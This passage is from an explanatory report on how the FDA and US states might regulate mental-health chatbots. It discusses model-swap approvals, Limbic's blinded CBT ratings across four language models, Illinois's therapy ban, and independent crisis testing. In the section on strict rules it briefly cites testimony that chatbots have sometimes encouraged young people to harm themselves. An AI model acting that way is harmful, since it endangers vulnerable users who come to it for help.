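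The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot work for the uses being tested. However, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices to market, infers that the FDA found Limbic's clinical evidence sufficient. Patients could easily make a similar mistake and take participation in the pilot for approval.

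### Whether approval of one version can cover the next

The FDA already lets a device maker describe planned updates in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without a new application. For generative devices, the agency would look at how specific the plan is, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance and inform users.

This is easiest when the maker controls the changes, but many chatbots run on another company's language model. At the 2025 meeting, Zuckerman said evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible for an agency with the FDA's resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted makers to test for drift before authorization, not afterward. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. His proposal is the most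 practical if models change every few months, but it depends on developers being honest about their own products.

Limbic has some evidence that a chatbot can perform just as well after its underlying model is replaced. According to Innolitics, 227 volunteers in Limbic's study each had one session with a human CBT therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks and instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts for CBT skill. The models averaged 3.2 alone and 4.5 inside the system, where they also outscored the human therapists. Limbic used four models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3), which differed in quality on their own but scored about the same inside the system.

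Approval could therefore plausibly cover a new model inside the same system. But the ratings measure fidelity in single sessions, and Limbic's earlier app showed no clear benefit over a workbook. A future model could also fail in ways that none of these four did. A maker could repeat the blinded ratings and safety tests before switching models, then track patients' symptoms afterward. If it also changed the users or the purpose, as NEDA did with Tessa, it would need a new trial.

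The FDA has not settled the question. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy, and took comments until October 19. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file on a base model to the FDA would not authorize that model for any use. Each device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective.

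### Early rules and strict rules

The best argument for regulating before trials exist is that people in crisis already use chatbots. A trial of whether AI safety planning prevents suicidal behavior would need thousands of participants, and a state that waited for one would leave users unprotected for years. A referral is easy to provide and seldom harmful, and lawmakers can add other requirements later.

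A weak rule can still do harm if companies use compliance with it to avoid liability. Abrams worried that FDA authorization would make it harder for injured users to hold a company responsible, and compliance with a state law could have the same effect. California's law limits this risk by stating that its duties add to those under other laws.

Strict rules create a different problem because they most restrict the products that developers have built and tested as therapy. An Illinois clinic can't offer Therabot to clients as therapy, even if staff read every message, and the ban seems to cover Unpacked as well. Yet those clients can use a general-purpose chatbot at home without a clinician monitoring the conversation. Jacobson warned the FDA against rigid rules for similar reasons. Zuckerman responded to this kind of argument in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*.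 She said a shortage of care doesn't make every option better than no care, because chatbots have sometimes encouraged young people to harm themselves.

Her objection is a good reason to require evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence once it exists. Illinois could exempt products that have beaten an active control in an independent trial. The state would still protect people from companies that falsely claim to offer therapy, and developers would have a reason to run the trial.

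Such an exemption would leave general-purpose chatbots untested. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT proposed to the FDA that companies give independent researchers access to their mental health products, who could then simulate crises and check each new version. The FDA could require this only for medical devices. A state could also require it for general-purpose chatbots, much as California's abandoned audits would have done for companion chatbots.
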